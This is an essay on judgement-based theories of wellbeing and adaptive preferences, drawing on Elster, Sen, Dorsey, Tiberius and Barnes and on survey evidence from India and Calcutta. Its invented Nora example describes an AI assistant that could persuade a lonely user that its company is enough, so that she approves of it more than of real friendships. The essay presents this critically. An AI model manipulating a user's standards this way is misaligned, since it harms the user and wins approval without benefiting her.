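# Adaptive and Manipulated Judgements of One's Own Good, and Whether Winning Approval Can Make Help Beneficial

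## What does it mean to say that help is good because the person helped approves of it?

In philosophy, wellbeing is what is good in itself for a person, as opposed to what is good for others or morally good. On some theories, a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she judges it to go well. These theories treat people as the authorities on their own lives. An old difficulty for them is that poverty, social pressure, persuasion and even a helper can change what a person judges to be good for her. If help is good whenever the person approves of it, a helper who cannot improve her life might try to win her approval instead. Philosophers have mostly discussed this difficulty with poor and oppressed people in mind, but it now also concerns AI systems, which many people consult about their lives and which developers often train to win users' approval.

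In *Happiness and Well-Being*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood draws two distinctions that clarify the question. The first is between what is morally better and what is better for the person. Korva, a student who loves meat, comes to think that buying it from factory farms is wrong, and Heathwood stipulates that she is right. Becoming vegetarian would be morally better but worse for her, because she would enjoy her meals less, drift away from her friends and lose some of her health. The second distinction is between what benefits a person in itself and what benefits her only through something else. A visit to the dentist is good for most people but does nothing for somebody without teeth, so its value must lie in what it leads to. Theories of wellbeing are about what benefits a person in itself, and so is the claim that approval makes help good.

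### Why a person's good should answer to her outlook

Heathwood uses the example of Ira, a contented man who takes no pleasure in company, to address whether people want friendship because it is good for them or it is good for them because they want it. Ira kept up friendships through his twenties because others had told him to. They always felt like duties and brought him nothing else he wanted, and when he let them lapse he wondered why he had not done so sooner. Heathwood concludes that the friendships never benefited him. He generalises this into the resonance constraint, on which nothing is good in itself for a person unless she has some positive attitude towards it or such an attitude is part of it. Peter Railton had earlier called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". L. W. Sumner holds that every theory of wellbeing must meet a similar demand. As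 Raibley (2010) reports it in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, a person's wellbeing must depend on her own concerns, the things she cares about and regards as mattering.

The verdict on Ira can be disputed. Heathwood himself mentions that a friendship without any warmth may not be a friendship at all, in which case Ira never had the good in question and his story is no evidence against it. Even if the verdict is right, it shows only that what leaves Ira cold cannot benefit him. Approval-based benefit, the view that help benefits a person because and to the extent that she approves of it, needs the much stronger claim that whatever he warms to does benefit him.

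The usual theories of wellbeing do not imply that help is good because the person helped approves of it. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025) starts from Derek Parfit's standard list of three. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in a positive balance of pleasant over unpleasant experiences. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that it consists in several goods, such as knowledge, love and friendship, some of which count whether or not the person cares for them. Ira's case most obviously challenges the objective-list theory, but what pleases a person or satisfies their desires can also differ from what they judge to be good for them.

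In an earlier working paper, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant describes a struggling artist who is miserable from poverty and rejection but still judges that painting is a better life for him than accountancy. If accountancy would make him happier, hedonism implies that he is wrong about his own good. Parfit gives the standard example for desire theories. Somebody injects you with an addictive drug, so that you wake each morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful, and you always have plenty. The simplest desire theory implies that your life has improved, because you now satisfy a strong desire every day. Raibley thinks this is plainly false, and that the theory goes wrong because desires do not always reflect what a person cares about. Someone may crave the injection without attaching any importance to it.

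### Three judgement-based theories

According to a judgement-based theory, something is good for a person because she judges it good for her, or would under stated conditions. Such a theory avoids both results, since the artist judges his life good and the addict does not judge the injection good. The three best-known theories of this kind differ in what the person has to judge and in how much depends on her judgement.

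Sumner's theory, from *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), concerns a person's life as a whole. Her life goes well for her to the extent that she endorses its conditions, or experiences them as satisfying, and her endorsement is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, points out that Sumner requires authenticity only of creatures capable of it, so for an animal or a small child enjoyment and suffering are enough. The theory resembles hedonism in that satisfaction is a state of mind and usually a pleasant one, but Plant shows that satisfaction has to matter as the person's verdict on her life. If it mattered because it felt good, every other good feeling ought to matter for the same reason, and the view would collapse into hedonism. Sumner trusts the verdict because nobody else has the standing to overrule it. When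 a person sees the conditions of her life clearly and endorses them, he calls her "sovereign over her well-being".

Plant himself rejects this view. He objects that if a person's verdict decides how well her life is going, she can settle the matter at any time and for any reason, and wellbeing cannot be that whimsical. Sumner's two conditions, that the verdict be informed and the person's own, do not obviously help, because a whim can meet both.

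Dale Dorsey's theory, which philosophers call judgement subjectivism, concerns particular things instead of the whole life. Dorsey reaches it in two steps. He argues first that a person's good must answer to what she values and not merely to what she wants, for much the reason that the drug case suggests. Then he identifies valuing something, in the sense that matters for wellbeing, with believing it good for oneself. Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, gives the exact form. A thing *x* is good in itself for a person *S* if and only if *S* would believe that *x* is good for *S*, supposing two things:

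- *S*'s beliefs about what is good for *S* had become coherent;
- *S* had fully considered all the relevant ways that *x* might be.

The first clause deals with conflicts between beliefs. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, recounts Dorsey's example of somebody who thinks it good for her to eat Julia Child's recipes and bad for her to eat French food. Julia Child's recipes are French, so she can't keep both beliefs, and Dorsey would drop the weaker or more peripheral one. The second clause deals with misconceptions. If a man believes that being president would be good for him, but would stop believing it once he understood what presidents do all day, he values something he has imagined rather than the presidency. Dorsey adds these clauses to find out what a person really values, not to improve her values, so a belief that looks foolish to everyone else can still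 satisfy them.

Kelley's objection shows how much this theory makes a person's good depend on her beliefs. Felicity, a philosophy professor, became convinced in a graduate seminar that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She later has a happy marriage, loving children and close friends, and plays the piano well. Mallory reached the same conclusion in a similar seminar and now lives in a secret prison where her captors torture her daily. Neither woman believes that anything is good or bad for her, and Kelley argues that no plausible requirement of coherence or consideration would change this. The theory therefore implies that nothing in Felicity's later life benefits her, that nothing in Mallory's harms her, and that their lives are equally good from the seminar onwards. A defender can object that these cases beg the question, but Kelley replies that almost any counterexample would then do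 the same, and he seems right about that. Mallory's case also has an implication for helpers. If she had not yet accepted the doctrine, a captor who convinced her of it, firmly enough for the belief to survive her full consideration, would on this theory no longer be harming her, even if he continued to torture her.

Valerie Tiberius's theory gives belief a smaller role. In *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, she holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she pursues and fulfils what she values, provided that her values suit her emotions, can be realised together, and are ones she sees as making her life go well. On this account, valuing something involves much more than wanting it. It requires a settled pattern of feeling and motivation towards the thing, and taking it as relevant to how one's life is going. A mother who values being a parent plans time with her child,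 enjoys it, minds missing the ballet recital, and considers her success as a parent when she asks herself how she is doing.

A person can also believe she has fulfilled a value when she has not, because most values have their own standard of success. And some values should be given up. If a person with anorexia values thinness above all else, that value destroys her health and with it most of what else she could value. But the grounds for criticizing a value must still come from the person's own other values and feelings. *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the 2018 book in which Tiberius develops the theory, raises this limit as a concern. Its examples are a person who spends most of her time counting blades of grass and a slave who has come to value slavery. Tiberius can reply that such people often have other values or feelings that conflict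 with these, but she must concede that under certain conditions their lives could go well for them.

Tiberius and Raibley have since restated the view together in a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Normative Ethics*, which the University of Kansas summarised in April 2026 in *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*. They hold that it is directly good for a person to prize things without conflict among her motives, judgements and feelings, and to realise them through her own agency. Value fulfilment is therefore only partly a judgement-based theory, because the person's judgement helps to fix what counts as success, but whether she achieves it depends on the world and her own activity.

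### Nora

In this invented example, Nora has moved to a new city and is lonely. Her AI assistant can help her in one of two ways. It can help her make friends, by finding groups she might like and encouraging her to go back a second time (Friends), or it can persuade her that its own company is enough (Comfort). The scores below, also invented, rate how well her life goes in each case out of 10, first by her original standard (the values and expectations she uses to judge this) and then by the standard that Comfort would give her. Friends leaves her original standard unchanged.

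| | No assistant | Friends | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Nora's original standard | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| By the standard Comfort gives her | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Nora experiences only one column of the table, and she judges it by the standard she has by then. She would rate it 4 if left alone, 7 after Friends, and 9 after Comfort. Someone who collected only her answers would conclude that Comfort had helped her most. But before the assistant started, she would have rated the life Comfort leads to below the lonely one she already had.

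### What approval can do

Suppose Nora has had Comfort for some months and says she is glad of it. Her approval might matter in three ways, and people who say that help is good because the person helped approves of it do not always say which they mean.

Her approval may itself be the benefit, in that being better off consists in judging her life, or the assistant's company, favourably. Judgement-based theories give approval this role, subject to various conditions.

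Nora's approval may only be evidence that the help is good for her. She knows how her evenings feel and what she misses, while a stranger has to guess. Plant takes this view of life-satisfaction surveys, which commonly ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The British Treasury uses the answers as its main measure of wellbeing when it appraises policies by their effects on wellbeing. Plant denies that wellbeing consists in the answers, but thinks they are useful because they capture something important about how people's lives are going. A hedonist or an objective list theorist can hold the same view.

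Approval may instead justify what the helper did, whether or not the help made her better off. Plant allows in his working paper that democratic legitimacy or justice may require us to respect people's views about their own good, even when we believe that overriding those views would make them better off. Help can also be beneficial but unjustified. An assistant that secretly read Nora's letters to find out whom she would get on with might do her a great deal of good, but it would still have had no right to read them.

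The roles come apart most sharply when the helper itself has produced the approval. Approval that Comfort would have produced whether or not Nora's life improved is poor evidence of improvement, in the way that a thermometer held over a match is a poor guide to the temperature of the room. Someone who treats approval as evidence can say this and look for better evidence. Someone who thinks that approval constitutes the benefit cannot, because on that view there is no room temperature apart from the reading. The problem that Nora's case raises belongs to this view above all, and it fits into three lines:

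1. If a person approves of the help she has received, then the help is good for her, because and to the extent that she approves of it.
2. A helper can cause a person to approve of its help.
3. So a helper can make its own help good for her by causing her to approve of it.

The conclusion follows, and on one reading it is harmless, because Friends also causes Nora to approve by helping her get the friends she wanted. But the first line doesn't distinguish between approval that a helper earns by meeting her standard and approval that it gets by replacing her standard. If her approval matches her scores, the first line even implies that Comfort is better than Friends, since she scores Comfort 9 and Friends 7.

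Parfit's drug case was a reason for preferring judgement to desire. The supplier creates a desire and then satisfies it, and the judgement-based theorist avoids the absurd result that this benefits the addict, because she does not think the injections good for her. But if a helper can also make her think so, the theorist can no longer avoid that result. The second line is hard to deny, since people change one another's standards all the time, so objections will mostly concern the first.

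Sumner, Dorsey and Tiberius would all reject the first premise as it stands. For Sumner, Nora's 9 counts only if her satisfaction is informed and autonomous. Dorsey would ask whether she would still believe the assistant's company was good for her if her beliefs were coherent and she had fully considered what that company is like. For Tiberius, much depends on whether Nora still cares about having friends. If she does, and has only stopped minding their absence, Comfort has left an important value of hers unfulfilled, whatever number she gives. Each of them could replace the first premise with a qualified one, but the argument would then also need a stronger second premise, that a helper can bring about approval that meets the qualifications. The scores alone don't show whether Comfort could do that, because they don't record how the assistant persuaded Nora or what she would think if she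 knew.

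## How do deprivation and social pressure change people's judgements of their own lives?

In Nora's case an assistant sets out to replace her standard. Hardship can also replace a person's standard, without anybody intending it. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference, meaning a preference or value that has adjusted to limited options or hard conditions. The term comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. The economist Amartya Sen did most to develop the worry that usually goes with it, which is that such adjustment makes our measures of welfare unreliable. Elster and Sen describe different processes, and much of the evidence people cite for these processes shows less than they think.

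### Elster's fox

Elster opens the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) with La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who sees grapes that look ripe, cannot reach them, and declares them too green and fit only for louts. Elster asks what a utilitarian who measures welfare by the satisfaction of wants can say about this fox. By that measure, the fox seems to lose nothing if somebody excludes him from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never get them, and it is hard to justify excluding him by a preference that the exclusion produced. Elster's general complaint is that wants may be "shaped by a process that preempts the choice", and so cannot settle how to choose.

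When a person finds that she cannot have something she wants, the unmet desire is painful, a case of what psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Her mind then relieves the pain by weakening the desire. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a chapter in the LibreTexts library, stresses that on Elster's account this adjustment, which he attributes to a drive, is not conscious.

La Fontaine's fox comes to believe something about the grapes that is probably false. A different fox might lose his appetite for grapes without believing anything untrue about them. Dorsey requires a person to fully consider what a thing is like, which would reveal the first fox's mistake. The second fox is the harder case for a judgement-based theory because he has made no mistake about grapes.

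People can also fit their wants to their options deliberately. A clerk who knows he will never be promoted may decide to care less about rank and put his energy into a choir. Stoics and Buddhists recommend something like this, and Elster calls it character planning. The clerk knows what he is doing and why, and he can reconsider. A colleague in the same position may just find himself saying that he never wanted the promotion. The two could give identical answers on a questionnaire.

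Learning is different, because somebody who has tried managing people and hated it has found out something about the job that the colleague has not. One way to tell the three people apart is to offer them all a promotion. The person who learned will turn it down again, while the colleague's contempt for rank may well disappear at once. The clerk might accept or refuse, but if he accepts, he will know that he is changing his mind. The test is imperfect, because people who have been resigned to an obstacle for decades can stay resigned after it is gone.

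### Sen on learning to expect little

Elster's mechanism requires a frustrated desire, which many deprived people never had because nobody around them lived any other way. Sen's argument also covers these people. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, observes that deprived groups may be accustomed to inequality, unaware that society could change, without hope of better circumstances and willing to accept the established order as legitimate. It makes good sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and reduce their desires to what seems feasible, since this saves them from constant disappointment. Their deprivations may then be "muted in the metric of happiness or desire fulfilment", even though they are still underfed and overworked.

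Adjusting to deprivation can be open and rational, and may even be the most sensible thing a person could do. But an observer is wrong to infer that her life is tolerable from the tolerable score she gives it. Sen therefore wants to assess wellbeing by a person's capabilities, meaning what she is able to do or be, such as be well nourished, read and write, or appear in public without shame.

Families can exert social pressure on how people judge their own lives. Some anthropologists had argued that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in parts of rural India, because a typical village woman, asked about her own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. Sen accepts that this happens but rejects the conclusion. People's sense of their own interests varies within such societies, and it can change sharply when women enter politics or paid work. He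 adds that acute inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". Given India's sex ratio, an absence of complaint is weak evidence of equality. In 1987 India had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. Sen calculates that India would have had some 30 million more women at the African ratio.

Sen also explains how a weak sense of one's own interests helps to perpetuate deprivation. Members of a household cooperate to produce what they live on, but they also have to divide it. Other things being equal, a woman will get a smaller share if she places less value on her own wellbeing, or if the members of the household, herself included, think she contributes little. Getting less food, schooling and free time then weakens her position in later divisions.

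He cites two studies suggesting that the way women earn money greatly affects how they see themselves and their work. Maria Mies studied lace makers in Narsapur whose products went to the world market. Their employers recruited them as housewives with a spare-time activity, the women came to believe that lace-making was not real work, and they could not bargain for a fair wage. Zarina Bhatty studied women in Allahabad who made beedis, which are cheap cigarettes. Most said their families treated them better because of their earnings, and they had a clear view of what their work was worth. Neither researcher followed the same women through a change of job, so the contrast does not prove that earning altered their view of themselves. Still, it is some of the better evidence that social pressure can change what a person counts as her own interest and achievement, and not only how she answers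 a question.

### Three ways for a score to rise

The term "adaptation" is too broad. If a person rates her life higher though her circumstances haven't changed, she may have come to value different things, come to expect less, or only be using the numbers differently. The first two are changes in her standard, while the third leaves both her standard and her judgement of her life unchanged.

Elena, an invented cellist, used to practise for hours, but since injuring her hand she can play for only 10 minutes a day before the pain stops her. Her friendships are as good as ever, and her satisfaction with them is 8 out of 10. In this example, her satisfaction with music is 10 times the minutes she plays divided by the minutes she expects to play. Soon after the injury she still expects to play for 50 minutes, so her satisfaction with music is 2 out of 10. Her rating of her life is the average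 of the two scores, with music counting twice as much as friends, so she rates her life (2 × 2 + 8) ÷ 3 = 4 out of 10.

Two years later she can still play for only 10 minutes, and she rates her life at 6. Any one of the following would explain her rating.

| | Soon after the injury | Values different things | Expects less | Uses the scale differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of playing a day | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
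| Minutes she expects | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Rating of music | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Rating of friends | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.7 |
| Weight of music to friends | 2 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Rating of her life | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the second column of figures, she has come to care more about her friends than about music, and the calculation becomes (2 + 2 × 8) ÷ 3. In the third, she has stopped hoping for more than 20 minutes, so she now rates 10 minutes as a 5. In the last, she has met patients in a far worse state and keeps the low numbers for lives like theirs. She is no more satisfied than before, but she now calls 4 what she used to call 1, and by the same rule 4 becomes 6, 7 becomes 8 and 10 stays 10.

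Researchers cannot tell these changes apart from the overall rating alone, but they can ask further questions. Only a change of values leaves both separate ratings as they were. To detect a change in scale use, a researcher can ask Elena whether she is more satisfied than she was two years ago. If she has only relabelled the numbers, she should say no, provided that she remembers correctly. Researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same vignette, a short description of a fictional person. If Elena's rating of the fictional cellist has risen along with her rating of her own life, a shift in the scale is a likely cause, though she may have come to expect less for everybody.

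On a judgement-based theory, a change in Elena's values or expectations may make her life better for her, depending on the theory's conditions. But if a helper only persuaded her to give her life higher ratings, that relabelling would not benefit her on any theory.

Real cases are harder to classify, because meeting worse-off patients might both lower Elena's expectations and stretch her scale. Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues (2022), in *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation*, argue that psychologists have relied too heavily on comparing adaptation to eyes getting used to the dark. The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell set this pattern in 1971, when they coined the phrase "hedonic treadmill" and assumed that the laws governing sensation also govern our response to money and prestige. Klausen and colleagues point out that many things can happen between a bad condition and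 a person's report of it. Someone living beside a noisy road may stop hearing the traffic, or hear it without noticing, or notice it without forming a judgement, or judge it unbearable and keep this to herself. She may also change her circumstances by moving house.

Their survey of earlier explanations includes lower aspirations, new priorities, and norms of modesty or gratitude. These norms are hard to classify, because someone who thinks it ungrateful to complain may be hiding her judgement or may have sincerely changed it. The levels also affect one another. As Klausen and colleagues note, a man who keeps judging that unemployment has made his life worse will probably feel worse as a result. Similarly, a habit of giving cheerful answers might in time make a person more cheerful.

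### Reported illness in India

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey of Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. The All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out the survey, and *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal 1949) reports the results. Sen noticed that many widowers complained of being in "indifferent health", but hardly any widows did. He takes this as a sign that the widows had come to accept discomfort and illness as part of ordinary life.

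This inference assumes that the widows were no healthier than the widowers. There is some evidence for this. Indian women of the period died at higher rates than men up to the age of 35 or 40, and Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, describes norms that exclude widows and discourage them from working. But later surveys do not repeat the Singur result. In India's national survey of 2004, older widows reported about 13 per cent more illness than older widowers. Perkins and colleagues (2016) studied 9,615 older Indians and found that widowhood was associated with worse health among women, including by the women's own ratings. Widows may have become more willing to report illness over those sixty years, or something about Singur or its interviewers may explain the first result. Either way, one survey from the year after a famine is weak evidence for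 a general claim about deprived people.

Sen's comparison between Indian states rests on much more data. Kerala has the country's highest literacy and longevity but also, by a wide margin, its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, with very poor schools and medical services, has the lowest reported rate. When Sen first drew attention to this in the early 1990s, life expectancy was above 70 in Kerala and 57 in India as a whole. Disease by disease, reported rates are higher still in the United States than in Kerala. Sen attributes the higher rates to greater awareness rather than worse health, arguing that people with schooling and access to doctors are better able to recognise illness, while people without them may take a treatable condition for a natural state. Regular visits to a doctor reduce illness and make people more aware of what remains.

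Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2022), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, test the idea more strictly by comparing individuals instead of states. They found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness in the national survey of 2014, whereas we might expect them to report less if disadvantage mutes reports of illness. They also describe an earlier analysis by Subramanian and colleagues, which used large national surveys from the 1990s and 2004. The odds of reporting any illness were 1.49 times as high for people with no formal education as for people with more schooling. Uneducated people were also about two and a half times as likely as people educated beyond secondary school to report illness in the previous 15 days. A study of Kerala alone, however, found that the highest-spending households were 41 per cent more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending.

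These results refute the strong version of Sen's claim, that deprivation silences complaint, but are compatible with a weaker version, that deprivation reduces it. If uneducated people were ill three times as often as educated people but reported only half of their illness, they would still report 50 per cent more than educated people who reported all of theirs. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* cites evidence for something like this, since the gap between rich and poor tends to be wider in malnutrition and mortality than in self-reported health. In some developing countries the rich have reported worse health than the poor, although poor children were far more likely to die.

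The surveys leave plenty of room for differences in reporting. India's earliest rounds counted a person as ill if, for instance, she had spent at least 24 hours in bed or could not carry on her normal activities. Later rounds counted any deviation from physical or mental wellbeing, which let each respondent decide what was normal. Often one member of the household answers for the others. So the Indian figures are mainly evidence of low expectations and uneven reporting. They do not show that people in Bihar value health less than people in Kerala, and Sen's critics and defenders can both accept this.

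Sen allows that some reports of ill health cannot be corrected by others. A headache or nausea is part of being unwell, and a doctor can hardly diagnose a pain in someone who feels none. But patients have no special knowledge of an undiagnosed infection. Judgements about a whole life involve both feelings and matters of which the person has no special knowledge, which is one reason they are harder to correct than answers to a health survey.

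### Living with illness and disability

People who have lived with a serious disability for years often rate their lives much higher than outsiders expect. Researchers call this the disability paradox, but it is a paradox only if outsiders judge such lives accurately. They may be focusing on the loss and overlooking the rest of the person's daily life.

All three of Elena's changes are possible here. *Does Self-Assessed Health Reflect the True Health State?* proposes, as a possible explanation for differences in reporting, that people who have been ill for a long time may report much better health than people newly ill with the same condition. By itself, this would show a change in expectations or in the use of the scale. According to Klausen and colleagues, new priorities and norms of gratitude appear mostly in qualitative research and in studies of particular conditions such as disability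 and old age. This is to be expected, because a long interview can record that somebody now cares more about her friends than about the cello, and a single rating out of 10 cannot. The clearest signs of changed values therefore come from the studies that produce the fewest comparable numbers.

We also can't assume that everyone eventually adapts fully. Brickman and Campbell's treadmill theory suggests that people return to roughly the same level of happiness whatever happens to them, but researchers have long disputed the evidence. In *The influence of evolution on subjective well-being*, Dézèque (2022) concludes from more recent data that the original theory must be abandoned. He also discusses poor fishermen in Bangladesh who rated their wellbeing about as highly as wealthy Westerners do. He warns that if people are generally biased towards thinking well of their lives, we should hesitate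 to infer from such ratings that wealth does nothing for happiness.

### The poor of Calcutta

The psychologists Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener asked some of the poorest people in the world about their lives directly. For *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (2001) they interviewed 83 people in Calcutta, some living in slum housing, some working in brothels and some sleeping on the streets. On average these people rated their lives as a whole slightly below neutral, and particular parts of their lives above it. The book *Authentic Happiness*, quoted in *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), gives the averages on a scale from 1 to 3:

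| | Average |
|---|---|
| Life as a whole, Calcutta's poor | 1.93 |
| Life as a whole, Calcutta university students | 2.43 |
| Morality | 2.56 |
| Food | 2.55 |
| Family | 2.50 |
| Friends | 2.40 |
| Income (the lowest of the particular ratings) | 2.12 |

The first two rows deserve as much attention as the high ratings for food and family, which readers tend to remember. The students are half a point ahead, which is a quarter of the whole scale. Every particular rating is above 2, so no weighted average of them could equal the overall rating of 1.93. When these people judged their lives as a whole, they must have taken account of something that the separate questions missed. A tendency to give generous ratings does not explain the results either, since it should have raised the overall rating as well.

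In 2006 the same psychologists, Biswas-Diener and Diener, extended the comparison to the United States. *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness* reports on 186 homeless people in Calcutta, in California and in a tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Average life satisfaction was positive among Calcutta's pavement dwellers and slightly negative in both American groups. Across the study, people were satisfied with matters to do with themselves but generally dissatisfied with their material conditions, so they had evidently not adapted to everything.

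Neither study shows that poverty changed anybody's values. The researchers questioned each person at only one stage of life, so they could not compare that person's standards with earlier ones. The samples were also not random. The World Database of Happiness entry *Biswas-Diener & Diener (2006)* classifies the second sample as purposive, meaning chosen to suit the study, and records that literate participants filled in questionnaires while illiterate ones answered aloud. People may well be less willing to complain to an interviewer than in writing.

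The researchers think that strong social ties account for much of the high satisfaction they found, an explanation that involves no adaptation. In *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, Biswas-Diener describes sex workers with bad childhoods and dismal working conditions who find comfort in their children, in one another and sometimes in their husbands. If a woman is satisfied with her family because it is a good one, her rating is accurate. Biswas-Diener also says that the results do not support the romantic picture of the noble poor.

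Other researchers later used the 2001 design in Nicaragua with sex workers, people living on a city dump and other poor people. The marginalised urban groups again rated their lives slightly below neutral. If hardship tends to push self-evaluations up, a poor person's low rating is harder to dismiss than a high one. The people in the first Calcutta study had most of the reasons Sen lists for settling for little, but still did not judge that their lives were going well.

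## By what standard could an adapted judgement be mistaken?

When a poor woman says that her life is good, her judgement may have adapted to hardship, but that only explains how she came to make it. To call it mistaken, one needs a standard that it fails to meet, and philosophers disagree about what that standard should be. Whatever makes an adapted judgement mistaken might also prevent a helper from making help beneficial just by winning the recipient's approval.

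### Is adaptation itself the fault?

Many philosophers think that preferences adapted to bad circumstances do not guide us to a person's good in the usual way, and they adjust their theories of wellbeing or justice to allow for this. In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dorsey (2018) argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He leaves open whether they are problematic. He argues that each explanation of what is wrong with them either fails or appeals to something other than adaptation, and that anyone who offers the second kind has given up the intuition they set out to explain.

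An invented case illustrates this dilemma. Rukmini grew up in a village where girls left school at 11. She badly wanted to stay on, but within a few years she no longer did, and at 30 she prefers her life at home to any amount of education. If it is wrong to take this preference as a guide to her good, the obvious explanation is that she formed it because she had no alternative. But people form most of their preferences within limits. A man who fails his trials as a footballer may turn to coaching and come to love it more than he loved playing, and nobody thinks this means coaching isn't good for him.

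Even if Rukmini's preference changed without her noticing, as in Elster's account of the fox, that does not show that it is not really her own, since most people come to love their native language without noticing it either. And if the problem is her lack of control, a girl whose wealthy parents steer her into the same life has the same problem, though she could have gone to any school she liked. The fault would then be a lack of autonomy, which can affect people who have not adapted to anything.

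Rukmini may not know what schooling offers, or she may still value learning but have stopped thinking about it. Either would be a fault in her judgement, but unadapted judgements can have the same faults, and not all adapted ones do. Dorsey separates shallow from deep adaptive preferences in *Adaptive preferences*, a chapter of an earlier book, and observes there that poor circumstances can shape what a person values. If Rukmini now values domestic life wholeheartedly and knows what she is missing, we cannot attribute any mistake in her judgement to ignorance or inner conflict.

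The remaining explanation is that a life without education is bad for her whatever she thinks. If so, a graduate who freely gives up her books for the same life is making the same mistake, and adaptation again does not explain the mistake.

Dorsey seems right about what could make a judgement mistaken, but adaptation may still be a useful warning sign. People who have had few options are more likely to be ignorant of alternatives, so an official who learns that Rukmini's village had no secondary school for girls has reason to ask her more questions. If her answers reveal no ignorance or conflict, the official cannot keep discounting her judgement just because it is adapted.

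The same goes for a judgement that somebody else has brought about. Suppose Rukmini's husband talked her out of wanting an education. On Dorsey's theory of wellbeing, her life at home would then be good for her, provided she would still judge it good if her beliefs were coherent and fully considered. This view doesn't support paternalism, meaning interference with a person for her own good and against her wishes, because nobody can claim to know her good better than she would on full consideration. But it gives her little protection from her husband.

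### Standing by an adapted preference

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends adaptive preferences. He counts a preference as adaptive if a person forms or changes it in response to the options she has, and he argues that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Preferences ordinarily give us some reason to act on them, though other reasons can outweigh it, and Bruckner thinks the same is true of adaptive preferences. He sets aside cases like that of La Fontaine's fox, in which the preference changes because of a false belief.

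Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal to decide which adaptive preferences are worth pursuing. Rukmini has good reason to live by her preference if she endorses it on reflection, but not if she wishes she were rid of it. Some philosophers object that a talented person who sets her aspirations very low to avoid frustration is wasting her life, even if she approves of having done so. Bruckner resists this objection, but concedes that he has not fully worked out what reflection requires. People can reflectively endorse irrational preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, but requiring full information about every alternative would be asking far too much.

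This test is harder for a helper to pass than a request for a rating, because the helper has to win the person's approval twice, once for the help and once for her preference for that sort of help. A thorough helper could still pass it. An assistant that persuaded Nora that its company was enough would probably also persuade her that this was a sensible thing to want. When she reflected on that preference, she would use the values that Comfort had given her.

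### The same preference at two dates

The result of her reflection could also depend on when she did it. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this problem prominent with her work on transformative experiences, which change what a person values in ways she could not fully foresee. Having a child is the usual example. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for her, and by the time she finds out, she may care about different things.

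The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo applies this idea to adaptive preferences, arguing that the same preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad from another. Once a transformative experience has given a person adaptive preferences, what she prefers can be better for her than the alternatives would now be. But before the change, a different transformation that would not have left her with adaptive preferences might have been better for her. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of wellbeing.

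Nora's scores have this pattern, since Comfort scores higher than Friends by the standard Comfort would give her, but lower by her original standard. It is less obvious that an objective-list theorist should agree, but Rukmini at 30 has children, close friends, and skills that she has spent half her life acquiring. If she left all this for college, she might lose a great deal of love and achievement and gain only some knowledge. At 11 she would have given up much less and gained much more.

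On Terlazzo's view, Rukmini can be right that she is now better off at home than at college, but wrong to infer that the village did her no harm by sending her home. This doesn't justify forcing her to leave, though there is a strong case for letting her daughters stay at school. A helper can create a benefit by creating approval, but only from the later point of view, and a comparison made from the earlier one may show that the same act was bad for the person it changed.

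### Disabled people's testimony

Most readers will agree that a woman in an invented example has missed out, because the writer can stipulate that she has. Philosophers who say the same about real people may be wrong. Barnes, in *Precis of The Minority Body*, makes this objection about physical disability, which she holds to be neutral with respect to wellbeing. On her view, disability by itself makes a life neither better nor worse, although it may often or always do some harm, and may combine with other things to make a particular person's life worse. Many disabled people say that they value being disabled. Critics reply that these people have merely adapted, but Barnes argues that this diagnosis is unjustified for most such testimony. She regards the habit of making it as testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker too little credence out of prejudice.

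She finds the account of adaptive preferences that she takes most seriously in the work of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. On this account, a preference is adaptive if it has changed because the person's options are constrained, and has changed towards something suboptimal. Constraint alone cannot discredit a preference, because every body constrains its owner. Men can't give birth, and two men can't have a child biologically related to both of them, but we do not conclude that contented men or gay couples are deceiving themselves. So the critic has to assume that disability is suboptimal, which disabled people's testimony gives us reason to doubt.

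Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, thinks this proves less than it seems to. A critic who thinks being gay is no worse than being straight can consistently apply the diagnosis to disability but not to homosexuality, though she will not convince anyone who disagrees with her about disability.

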